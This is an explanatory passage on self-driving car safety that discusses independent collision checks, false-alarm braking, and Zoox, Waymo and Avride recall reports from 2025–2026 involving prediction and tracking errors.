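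The check is independent only if it keeps its own record of where objects have been. If it had used the tracking history from Uber's software, it would have lost the record of the woman's movement each time the software reclassified her.

The main objection to this check is that it would cause many false alarms. A pedestrian who walks towards the kerb and is about to stop has the same position and speed as one who is about to step into the road. Braking for both can also cause accidents. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was speeding up, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the car. This is a good reason to use the check only when a collision is close, as Volvo's emergency brake did. At longer range, an object's class still helps to estimate whether it will stop, turn or continue.

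In 2026, the NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for partially automated cars, under which technologies such as automatic emergency braking would operate while the automation is running. The recommendation applies to cars with a human driver, not robotaxis.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Zoox and Avride do not seem to have attributed a collision to a prediction based on an object's class or orientation in any of their recalls from these two years. Other companies' filings may include such a case.

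The closest match is an April 2025 collision in Las Vegas between an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car, described in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Zoox found that when its vehicles drove faster than 40 mph and another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the road. By the time the prediction proved wrong, it could be too late to avoid a collision. Zoox doesn't mention the other car's shape or class, and a check that assumed constant speed might have made the same mistake while the car was still creeping forward.

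Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a tracking failure with a different cause. An e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. At very low speeds, the software could stop detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle. As in Tempe, the software lost information about someone it had detected earlier, but Zoox doesn't attribute this to a change in how it classified the person.

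A Waymo recall from November 2026 also involves something that disappeared from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a robotaxi was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) suggests that the software stopped taking the officer's signal into account. If so, the error was the opposite of Cruise's, which was to rely too long on something out of sight.

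Another Waymo recall followed a change in how its software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars that had stopped for a school bus were wrongly classified as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The error was more about who should give way than how anything was moving, and it caused no collisions. In November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

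Recall filings are weak evidence that class-based errors have disappeared, because companies can describe a defect without explaining its technical cause. For example, Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes unsafe lane changes to "scenario-dependent constraints", which could mean a wrong prediction about another car or a fault in planning the manoeuvre. Waymo and Cruise entered "not reported" in the cause field of their filings on the Phoenix and San Francisco collisions.
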